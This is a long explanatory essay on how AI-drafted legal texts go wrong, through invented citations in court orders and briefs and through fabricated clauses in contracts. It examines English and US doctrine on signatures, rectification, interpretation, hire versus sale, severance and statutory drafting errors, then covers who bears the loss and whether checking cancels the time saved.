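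One prominent contract case of 2026 involved ChatGPT, but the chatbot cannot have drafted the contract, which dates from 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a dispute over the South Korean publisher Krafton's purchase of a game studio. The deal promised up to $250 million more if the studio met revenue targets, and it let the studio's leaders keep control unless Krafton had cause to dismiss them. In March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Krafton's chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching the agreement.

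The Krafton case suggests how an invented clause could be discovered. The chief executive's chat records became evidence against the company. In a dispute over the excavator contract, the plant company's prompt would show that it had told the model nobody had agreed a cap.

### How false cases entered a judge's order

Court documents are easier to study because the other side, the judge and the public can read them. Most are arguments, which create no rights or duties. But in many American courts, a judge asks one side's lawyer to draft an order for the judge to sign. This proposed order, like a bill or an unsigned contract, is a draft of text meant to have legal force.

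The Georgia Supreme Court's decision in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, issued on 5 May 2026, shows how invented law can get into a court order. Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked for a new trial. An assistant district attorney used AI to write the state's brief against her request and did not verify the cases it cited. The prosecutor also used AI for the proposed order, which contained some of the same cases. On 12 September 2025, the trial judge denied Payne's request in an order that the prosecutor had largely prepared and that contained false citations.

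The errors surfaced on appeal. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that at the hearing, the chief justice counted at least five citations to cases that do not exist and at least five more to cases that do not support the points they were cited for. Three quotations were also invented. The prosecutor first said she did not believe the citations had been in her version of the order, which someone had revised. She later acknowledged in an affidavit that the AI-generated citations had gone into the order unchecked.

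Her review missed some of the errors. The Supreme Court had listed nine bad citations in the trial judge's order. The prosecutor identified twelve more in her earlier filings and described them as cases that did not support her points. The justices found that one of the twelve, *Bryant v. State*, appears not to exist. They also found another misused case, *Hamm v. State*, that she had not listed. Both cases appear in the trial judge's order, so it contained at least eleven bad citations. If a lawyer under Supreme Court scrutiny can overlook such errors, someone doing a routine check of a contract may overlook them too.

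The Supreme Court cancelled the faulty order, which had stood for nearly eight months, without deciding whether Payne should have a new trial. It told the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared, and it suspended the prosecutor from appearing before the Supreme Court for six months.

The trial judge might have denied the request even without the false citations, but the case shows that a signature is poor evidence that anyone checked the text. The judge had the authority and the legal training to reject the draft, while most people who sign a contract don't have both.

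Georgia judges have since tightened their rules. Ellerbe's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026) expressly covers proposed orders as well as briefs, and it also applies to people without lawyers. In October 2026, WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reported that Cherokee County's Superior Court now requires parties to disclose AI use in their motions. Disclosure helps a judge decide which filings to check more closely, but the judge or a clerk still has to look up the cases and read them.

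### A correction that hid the error

In the Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the plaintiffs filed a brief in January 2026 that contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The defendants pointed out these errors five days later. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. They filed a corrected brief the next day.

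The corrected brief kept the false statements but removed the quotation marks around them. For example, it still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that company leaders' financial stakes almost always align with those of their companies. *Perconti* does not state that principle and concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit. The lawyers nevertheless told the court that their authorities were real and supported their arguments.

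The correction removed the quotation marks, which made the error harder to find. Anyone can check a quotation by searching the case for the exact words. Without quotation marks, the same sentence looks like a lawyer's summary, and a reader has to study the case to find out that it is false. Deleting the reference to the "Equipment Hire Act 2011" from the excavator contract but keeping the notice duty would also make that error harder to find.

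The lawyers said they had used the tool to revise the brief's text, which sounds safer than asking it to find cases. The judge had not yet established which errors the revision introduced, and ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to give a timeline of how he and his colleagues had used the tool. A lawyer might similarly ask a model to tidy the wording of a finished contract and then check only the grammar.

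The order of 1 July 2026 required him and his firm to explain why the court should not penalise them, so it was not itself a penalty. His clients had already, in February, won the disputed point despite the errors.

### What incident counts leave out

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025, before the Georgia and Delaware decisions. Because it covers only decisions, it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge ignored or dealt with informally.

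The number of recorded incidents depends on several things at once:

N = D × e × f × r

Here D is the number of documents that people draft with AI and file, e is the share that contain an error, f is the share of those errors that someone detects, and r is the share of detected errors that lead to a published decision. If lawyers file four times as many AI-drafted documents while better models halve the error rate, N still doubles. N can also rise because judges check more carefully. The count can therefore grow even as models become more accurate.

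The count also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. A search of a legal database can show within a minute that a case does not exist, and judges are quick to condemn made-up cases in writing. An argument that omits a helpful fact or describes a real case slightly wrongly may pass as ordinary weak advocacy. Invented cases therefore probably make up a larger share of recorded incidents than of all model errors. Contracts cite few cases, so their most common errors may be ones that seldom appear in court records.

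Measuring an error rate requires a sample of drafts chosen without knowing whether they were faulty. The Office of Legislative Counsel is well placed to collect one for bills. In a 2025 statement, Burke mentioned a new system that keeps clients' emails and drafts together, so the office may have both a sponsor's instructions and the successive versions of a bill. Its lawyers could randomly select bills that arrived as finished text and count how often they had to correct a citation, a definition or a tax term. They would still need staff to tell them which of the bills a chatbot had written.

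## What a false clause does to validity and reliance

An invented clause usually binds the people who sign the contract. Under the objective theory of contract, English courts decide what two parties agreed by considering how a reasonable observer would understand their words and conduct, whatever either party privately had in mind. If the plant company and the builder both sign the excavator draft, a reasonable observer would conclude that they accepted everything in it, including the £100,000 liability cap that they never agreed.

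### What a signature does

The leading case is *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited*, decided in 1934. A buyer signed an order form for a slot machine that did not work. She lost her claim because small print on the form, which she had not read, excluded every implied warranty. Lord Justice Scrutton held that a signature binds the signer unless there was fraud or misrepresentation, and that it is "wholly immaterial" whether the signer read the document. Legislation has since restricted exclusion clauses like this one, but the rule about signatures still stands.

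The exception for misrepresentation matters when a summary accompanies a contract. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), reproduced in the law database Trans-Lex, a customer took a wedding dress to be cleaned and asked why she had to sign a receipt. The shop assistant replied that the company would not accept liability for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins, but the clause excluded liability for all damage. When the dress came back stained, the company could not rely on the clause, even though the assistant had made an honest mistake.

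If the plant company emails the builder an AI-generated summary that wrongly says the liability cap applies only to late delivery, then under *Curtis* the company probably could not use the cap against a claim about a faulty machine. But if the builder asks its own chatbot to summarise the contract and gets the same wrong answer, the exception does not apply, because the misstatement did not come from the other party.

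English law also has a defence for people who sign a document radically different from what they believed it to be, but it rarely succeeds. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow with broken glasses signed away her house believing she was giving it to her nephew, and the House of Lords held her to the document. A company that could have read its own hire agreement has little chance of succeeding with this defence.

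### Whether a court would remove the cap

Suppose a fault in the excavator costs the builder £300,000 and the plant company relies on the cap. The builder could ask for rectification, in which a court corrects a document that fails to record what the parties intended.

The closest precedent is *FSHC Group Holdings Ltd v GLAS Trust Corpn Ltd* (2019), in which the invented obligations came from lawyers. A parent company had agreed to provide security over a shareholder loan as part of a corporate acquisition in 2012. Gatehouse Chambers' *Rectification Rectified* (2019) recounts that the security was found to be missing four years later. The parent then signed deeds to supply it, but these also imposed onerous obligations that nobody had discussed. The trial judge found that both sides had intended only to supply the security, and that their communications had made this clear. He rectified the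 deeds, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

The court set out two situations in which it will rectify a document for a mistake both parties made. If the document was meant to carry out an earlier binding contract, the court compares the two objectively. If there was no earlier contract, the parties must actually have had the same intention when they signed, and their communications must have shown each of them that the other shared it.

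The plant company's instructions to the model would help the builder, but they prove only the company's intention. The builder would also have to prove its own intention and show that the two had communicated. An email reading "the terms below are the whole deal" would be strong evidence. If both sides had instead expected the draft to include "the usual terms", the company could argue that they intended to accept ordinary clauses such as a liability cap. Rectification would then probably fail.

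A different form of rectification applies when only one party is mistaken. According to i-law, the court may correct the document if one side let the other sign it, knowing that the other intended something else. A negotiator who notices a helpful error in the other side's draft and keeps quiet therefore risks having it corrected. Maitland Chambers' *Littman & Anor v Aspen Oil (Broking) Ltd* reports that in a 2005 lease dispute, most of the appeal judges were inclined to think that a deliberate attempt to exploit an obvious drafting error justified rectification. But the mistaken party must prove what the other side knew, so this argument is not available if the plant company never noticed the cap.

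Courts can also correct some errors by interpretation, without a claim for rectification. *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd* (2009) concerned a housebuilder, Persimmon, that was developing land in London for its owner, Chartbrook. The contract gave Chartbrook an extra payment for each flat, which it defined as "23.4% of the price achieved for each Residential Unit in excess of" a minimum value, less certain costs. For a typical flat the minimum was £53,438. Ignoring the costs, the two sides read the definition as follows:

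Chartbrook: 0.234 × (price − £53,438)

Persimmon: (0.234 × price) − £53,438

On a flat that sold for £250,000, Chartbrook's reading of the payment formula gives £45,996 and Persimmon's gives £5,062. Across the whole development, the payment was either £4,484,862 or £897,051. Chartbrook's reading followed ordinary grammar, but the House of Lords chose Persimmon's because only Persimmon's made commercial sense of the contract's structure. Lord Hoffmann held that a court may correct any amount of wording if it is clear both that something has gone wrong with the language and what a reasonable person would have understood the parties to mean.

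The cap would fail this test because nothing has gone wrong with its language, and commercial contracts often contain similar caps. Lord Hoffmann added that a term may favour one side because it was agreed in exchange for a concession elsewhere, or because the other side made a bad bargain, so one-sidedness alone does not prove an error. A judge interpreting a contract also generally cannot consider the parties' negotiations, so the emails that would show that the cap was invented are inadmissible for this purpose. They are admissible in a claim for rectification, so that is the better route for the builder.

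A contract can also be void if both parties made the same fundamental mistake, but this rule is narrow. In *Great Peace Shipping Limited v Tsavliris (International) Limited* (2002), a salvage company hired a ship to stand by a damaged vessel, believing that the two were about 35 miles apart when they were about 410 miles apart. The Court of Appeal still enforced the contract, because the ship could have arrived in time to do useful work. A mistaken belief that a hire agreement contains no cap would be far from fundamental enough, since the builder can still hire and use the excavator. A void contract would not suit the builder anyway, because it would leave no claim for breach.

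### Control of unfair terms

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 may help the builder more than any of these doctrines, because the builder need not prove a mistake. A business that limits its liability for negligence or for supplying an unsuitable machine must prove that the limit is reasonable. For a cap at a fixed sum, the court considers what resources the plant company had for meeting a claim and whether it could have bought insurance. The court can also consider whether the customer knew, or should have known, about the clause.

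Another part of the Act applies the same test to limits on liability for breach of contract generally, but between businesses that part covers only a company's "written standard terms of business". A contract that a model generated for a single deal may not count as standard terms. The builder could then lose some protection it would have had if the plant company had used its own printed form.

Between businesses, the Act mostly controls clauses that exclude or limit liability. It would not affect an invented duty to give 14 days' notice or an invented fee for early return. Consumers have wider protection because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops almost any kind of unfair term from binding them.

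### When a hire becomes a sale

A contract's terms determine its type, even if a party has signed a statement to the contrary. In *Street v Mountford*, the occupier had signed a declaration that her "licence" did not give her a tenancy protected by the Rent Acts, but the House of Lords still held that she was a tenant. Lord Templeman compared the landlord to a manufacturer who makes a five-pronged digging fork and insists that it is a spade. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that his call for courts to watch for sham documents is going out of fashion, but the distinction between tenants and licensees remains relevant.

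In the excavator draft, ownership passes to the builder on the last payment. Two Victorian cases show how much this can matter to people who never signed the contract. In *Lee v Butler* (1893), Mrs Lloyd took furniture under an agreement that described her payments as rent. She had to pay £1 in May 1892 and £96 4s in August, and would then own the furniture. Because she was bound to make both payments, she had agreed to buy the furniture, so she could pass ownership to an innocent buyer before she finished paying.

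Two years later the House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Helby v Matthews*. Charles Brewster took a piano for 36 monthly payments of 10s 6d, after which it would be his. After seven payments he pawned it for £4 10s. Under the Factors Act 1889, the pawnbrokers could have relied on the pledge if Brewster had "bought or agreed to buy" the piano. But his agreement let him return it at any time and pay nothing further. He had an option to buy but no duty to, and the owner therefore got the piano back. The judges thought both sides probably expected a sale, but held that this made no difference.

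If the excavator draft gives the builder no right to end the hire early, it resembles *Lee v Butler*. The builder must pay £48,000 over 24 months and will then own the machine. The Sale of Goods Act 1979 contains a similar rule, although it excludes some consumer credit agreements. If the builder sold and delivered the excavator after three payments, a buyer who acted in good faith and did not know of the plant company's rights might be able to keep it. The company would be left with the £6,000 it had received and a claim against the builder, which could be worthless if the builder was insolvent.

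Rectification might restore the hire between the plant company and the builder, but courts generally refuse to rectify a document at the expense of a third party who bought in good faith. So the company's emails, however clear, would not get the machine back from the buyer.

English courts still apply the distinction strictly. In *Close Asset Finance Ltd v Care Graphics Machinery Ltd* (2000), the hirers could buy equipment for £50 after paying substantial sums in hire. They were very likely to buy it but did not have to, so they could not pass ownership to anyone else before exercising the option.

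American law draws its line in a different place. Section 1-203 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states adopt with local changes, separates a true lease from a security interest. A security interest is a right over property that secures a debt, such as the unpaid price of a machine. The New York text, published by the New York State Senate as *Lease Distinguished From Security Interest* (2014), classifies a "lease" as a security interest if the customer cannot end its payments early and at least one of these conditions holds:

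- The original term lasts at least as long as the goods' remaining economic life.
- The customer must renew for the rest of that life or must become the owner.
- The customer can renew for the rest of that life for little or nothing extra.
- The customer can buy the goods for little or nothing extra.

A price counts as nominal if it is less than what the customer would foreseeably have to spend if they didn't buy. If the builder would have to spend $3,000 on transport to return an excavator, an option to buy it for $100 is nominal.

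The table compares the English and New York rules.

| What the contract provides | England: has the customer "agreed to buy"? | New York: is it a security interest? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer makes every payment, then returns the machine | No | Usually not, unless the term uses up the machine's economic life |
| The customer must make every payment and may then buy for a nominal sum | No | Yes |
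| The customer must make every payment and then becomes the owner | Yes | Yes |
| The customer becomes the owner after the last payment but may return the machine at any time before | No | It depends on the facts |

A model that copied a $1 purchase option into a New York lease could therefore turn the lease into a security interest, although an English contract with the same option would still be a hire. The change would matter most if the builder went bankrupt. A lessor can normally take its machine back, but the holder of a security interest can usually do so only if it has already filed a public notice. A plant company that thought it had a lease would have had no reason to file, so the machine could go to the builder's other creditors.

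The parties' shared belief would not help the plant company. *Official Comments to Article 1*, by ALI and NCCUSL, which drafted the Code, explains that an earlier test based on intention had "led to unfortunate results", so the current section focuses on economics. Greenwald, Spivey and Gross cite an Illinois case in which the court treated intention as irrelevant, but add that in bankruptcy the debtor must prove that a document in the form of a lease is something else.

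### When a false statement of law matters

A reference to an Act that does not exist often has no legal effect. If both sides sign the excavator draft, the 14-day notice duty binds the plant company because it promised to give notice, and the reference to the "Equipment Hire Act 2011" adds nothing. If the draft cites a real Act under a slightly wrong title, a court would probably read the citation as referring to the real Act, since both the error and its correction are obvious.

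A false reference matters if the clause depends on it for its content. A clause that charges interest "at the rate set by the Equipment Hire Act 2011" sets no rate, because no such Act exists. A court might disregard the clause, and the plant company would then have to rely on the statutory interest on late payments between businesses.

A term based on a mistake about the law can also be unenforceable. In the earlier example of a three-month deposit on a £900-a-month flat in England, the tenant would not have to pay the £1,662 above the limit in the Tenant Fees Act 2019. The rest of the tenancy remains in force.

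That protection helps only a tenant who knows about it. Similarly, a generated sales contract might state that a consumer has seven days to reject a faulty laptop, when the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives 30. The clause cannot take away the longer period, but a buyer who finds a fault on the tenth day may read the contract and give up. The seller then never has to enforce the clause in court, so nobody finds out that it is void.

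A false statement of law can also lead to damages. In *Pankhania v Hackney* (2002), an auction catalogue stated that the operator of a car park was a licensee whom the new owner could remove on three months' notice, but the operator was a tenant with statutory protection. The High Court held the sellers liable to the buyers for misrepresentation and rejected the older view that a misstatement of law could not support such a claim. A generated sales document that confuses a licence with a tenancy could have the same result.

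### Nonsense, contradictions and severance

"The Owner shall pay the Owner £2,000" would be the easiest line in the excavator draft to correct, although it looks like the worst. The only sensible reading is that the Hirer pays, so the error meets both of Lord Hoffmann's requirements. The appeal judges in *Littman* corrected a similar slip, where a clause about ending a lease named the landlord instead of the tenant. They described it as a mistake any drafter could easily make.

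The conflicting hire periods are harder to fix because it is unclear which one is correct. If the contract also states a total charge of £48,000, a court can infer that 24 is correct. Otherwise the parties may need rectification, which would allow them to use the emails as evidence.

If nothing settles an essential term, the contract may be too uncertain to enforce. In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), a buyer agreed to pay for a van "on hire-purchase terms" over two years. Such terms varied so much that the House of Lords could not tell what the parties had agreed and found no contract. But a meaningless clause need not invalidate the rest of the contract. In *Nicolene v Simmonds* (1953), a contract for steel bars referred to "the usual conditions of acceptance", but no such conditions existed. The Court of Appeal ignored the phrase and enforced the sale.

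Courts can also sever, or cut out, a clause that is clear but unlawful, if the rest of the contract works without it. Walter (2026), in *When a Contract Goes Too Far, Will a Court Fix It?*, explains the limits in American law. Under the strict "blue-pencil" rule, a court may delete words but not add or change them. If a ban on competing covers "New Jersey, New York and the United States", the court can delete the last four words and enforce the rest. If the ban lasts five years and only one year would be lawful, deleting the number leaves no usable period, so the employer loses the whole ban. New York and New Jersey courts are more flexible.

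An invented number can make a party lose a protection it had negotiated. Many contracts contain a severability clause, meant to preserve the rest of the contract if one provision fails. Walter describes this clause as evidence of what the parties wanted, which a court need not follow if the failed provision was central to the deal.

Visible nonsense may therefore do less harm than a plausible false term. Nonsense is easier to notice before signing and easier for a court to correct afterwards, whereas a court interpreting the contract would probably leave the £100,000 cap in place.

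Errors that a court can correct may still be expensive. Three of the nine judges who heard *Chartbrook* preferred the literal reading, and the parties needed two appeals to get an answer. Most hires end without a large claim, so most parties would never argue about the cap, but a contradiction about the hire period could still cause a dispute between them.

### Errors in enacted law

Courts cannot rectify a statute by looking at the sponsor's instructions. Once enacted, an error is generally law until the legislature amends it, although judges can sometimes correct an obvious drafting mistake through interpretation.

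*Inco Europe Ltd and Others v First Choice Distribution* (2000) is the leading British example. The Arbitration Act 1996 had amended an older provision about appeals. Read literally, the new words removed the right to appeal when a judge refused to pause a lawsuit so that the parties could go to arbitration. Nothing suggested that Parliament had wanted this. The House of Lords read extra words into the provision and kept the right of appeal. Lord Nicholls required a court to be sure of three things before it does this:

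1. The purpose of the provision.
2. That the drafter and Parliament failed by inadvertence to give effect to that purpose.
3. The substance of what Parliament would have enacted if someone had noticed the error, although not its exact words.

Even then, a court may refuse if the change is too large or the statute creates a criminal offence.

In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), the US Supreme Court declined to correct a probable drafting error in the Bankruptcy Code. Until 1994, the Code let courts award fees to a list of people that ended with "or to the debtor's attorney". Congress deleted those words in a reform Act, which left the list without an "or" before its last item, while a later part of the same sentence still mentioned an attorney. A lawyer who had worked for a bankrupt company argued that Congress had cut the words by accident.

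The Court held that a provision can be "awkward, and even ungrammatical" without being ambiguous. The text had a workable meaning. A debtor's lawyer could be paid from the bankrupt estate in this kind of case only if the trustee had employed the lawyer with the court's approval. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought judges should examine legislative history whenever a drafting slip plausibly explains a significant change in the law.

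The two countries are closer than these cases suggest. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents* (1993), the Supreme Court corrected misplaced quotation marks that made it look as if Congress had repealed a law. Judges in both countries are more willing to correct an error when the text plainly does not work and only one correction is plausible.

AI-drafted bills could contain either kind of error. Suppose an amendment replaces "six months" in section 12(3), but those words appear only in section 12(4). The mistake is clear, and a court might correct it. Correction is harder to justify when a bill creates a tax deduction but its sponsor wanted a credit, because the deduction works as written. Under *Lamie*, a court would apply the deduction. Under *Inco*, a court could correct it only if it were sure that Parliament, and not just the sponsor, had meant to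 enact a credit, and members who voted for the bill may have read "deduction" and approved of it.

### Who bears the loss

The law review article *Artificial Incompetence?* (2026) discusses who should be accountable when an AI-drafted contract harms someone, and includes the model as a candidate. A model has no legal personality and no money, so courts have to choose among the people and companies involved.

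The person who signs usually bears the loss first, because the clause binds them. A business that uses a model to deal with customers is also responsible for the model's output. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

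The small-claims tribunal's ruling does not bind other courts. It also concerned a customer who relied on wrong information, whereas the builder would be complaining about a term it had signed. But its reasoning would make it hard for the plant company to disown a false summary of the contract by blaming the model.

When a contract is ambiguous, courts sometimes interpret it against the party that put it forward. Strip-Till Farmer's *When AI Becomes a Drafter of Contracts* points out that the rules of interpretation have always assumed a human drafter. A court can still treat the excavator draft as the plant company's document because the company chose to offer it, just as it could if an outside lawyer had written it. The rule is harder to apply when both parties typed their wishes into the same chatbot and neither put the contract forward.

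A client may be able to recover from their own lawyer. Lawyers owe their clients reasonable care and skill, and a lawyer who passes on a generated draft without comparing it with the instructions is likely to breach that duty. If the builder lost £300,000, a builder's lawyer who missed the cap could owe the £200,000 that the builder cannot recover from the plant company, provided the company would have signed without a cap. The builder could not normally sue the plant company's lawyer, who generally owes the builder no duty. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), an article for the University of Auckland, the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj expects such negligence claims and compares them to Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government for a report with mistakes that AI had allegedly produced.

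The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and cannot do. How much they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is guidance on the association's model rules, and each state enforces its own version.

Most of the newer rules concern documents that lawyers file in court. *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* (Paykin, 2026) describes a New York court rule that took effect on 1 June 2026. It lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it, but requires them to make sure that their papers contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. A bill in the state legislature would go further and require an affidavit with every AI-assisted filing. Paykin argues that courts already have enough power to punish false citations, and that the bill defines generative AI so broadly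 that it would cover spell-checkers.

A contract that no one files in court falls outside both measures. California's Senate Bill 574 may be broader. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026) reported in January that the bill would require lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify citations "and other material generated by AI". If that wording covers contracts, a lawyer could be disciplined for an unchecked clause even if nobody sued over it, but the bill would not determine whether the clause was valid.

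The tool's supplier is the hardest party to hold liable. Its terms of use typically warn that output may be wrong and cap what a customer can recover. The European Union's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as those a bad contract causes.

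Regulators can act against exaggerated advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer, which it claimed could produce valid legal documents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. An order finalised in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and it prohibits the company from claiming without evidence that its service matches a human professional. The FTC based its case on what DoNotPay had promised, so a provider that warns its users to check every draft would be in a much stronger position.

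### Whether checking cancels the savings

Responsibility falls mainly on signatories and their lawyers, so someone has to check a generated draft. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that any efficiency gain from AI will bring a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand. He expects the net value of AI to lawyers to be negligible in many cases once that work is counted.

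A generated draft saves time only if

prompting + checking + repair < the time the usual method takes

Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to adapt a template for the excavator hire and check the changes, or 5 minutes to prompt a model for a draft. If checking and repairing that draft takes 50 minutes, the lawyer saves 5 minutes. If it takes 70, the lawyer loses 15.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence and himself accepts that AI sometimes helps. Lawyers adopt AI for particular parts of their work, so a tool unsuitable for legal research can still be worth using for other tasks. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly finds that verification is a light burden for low-stakes tasks and a heavy one for core legal work.

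The reply is right that the paradox cannot be a general law. Checking does not necessarily take more time as AI saves more, and lawyers have to check drafts by colleagues and opponents anyway, so only the extra checking should count against AI. The time needed also depends on the type of error, since false citations are much quicker to find than invented clauses.

Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest for long contracts written for a single deal, where the instructions are short and almost every clause is new. A missed clause is also hardest to undo after signature in these contracts. The argument is weaker for a standard hire based on a trusted template, where little of the text is new.

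How lawyers charge affects whether they check AI drafts. Opinion 512 allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for time spent prompting the tool and reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved, so the client pays for the checking. Under a fixed fee, the lawyer bears that cost and has a financial reason to cut the review short.
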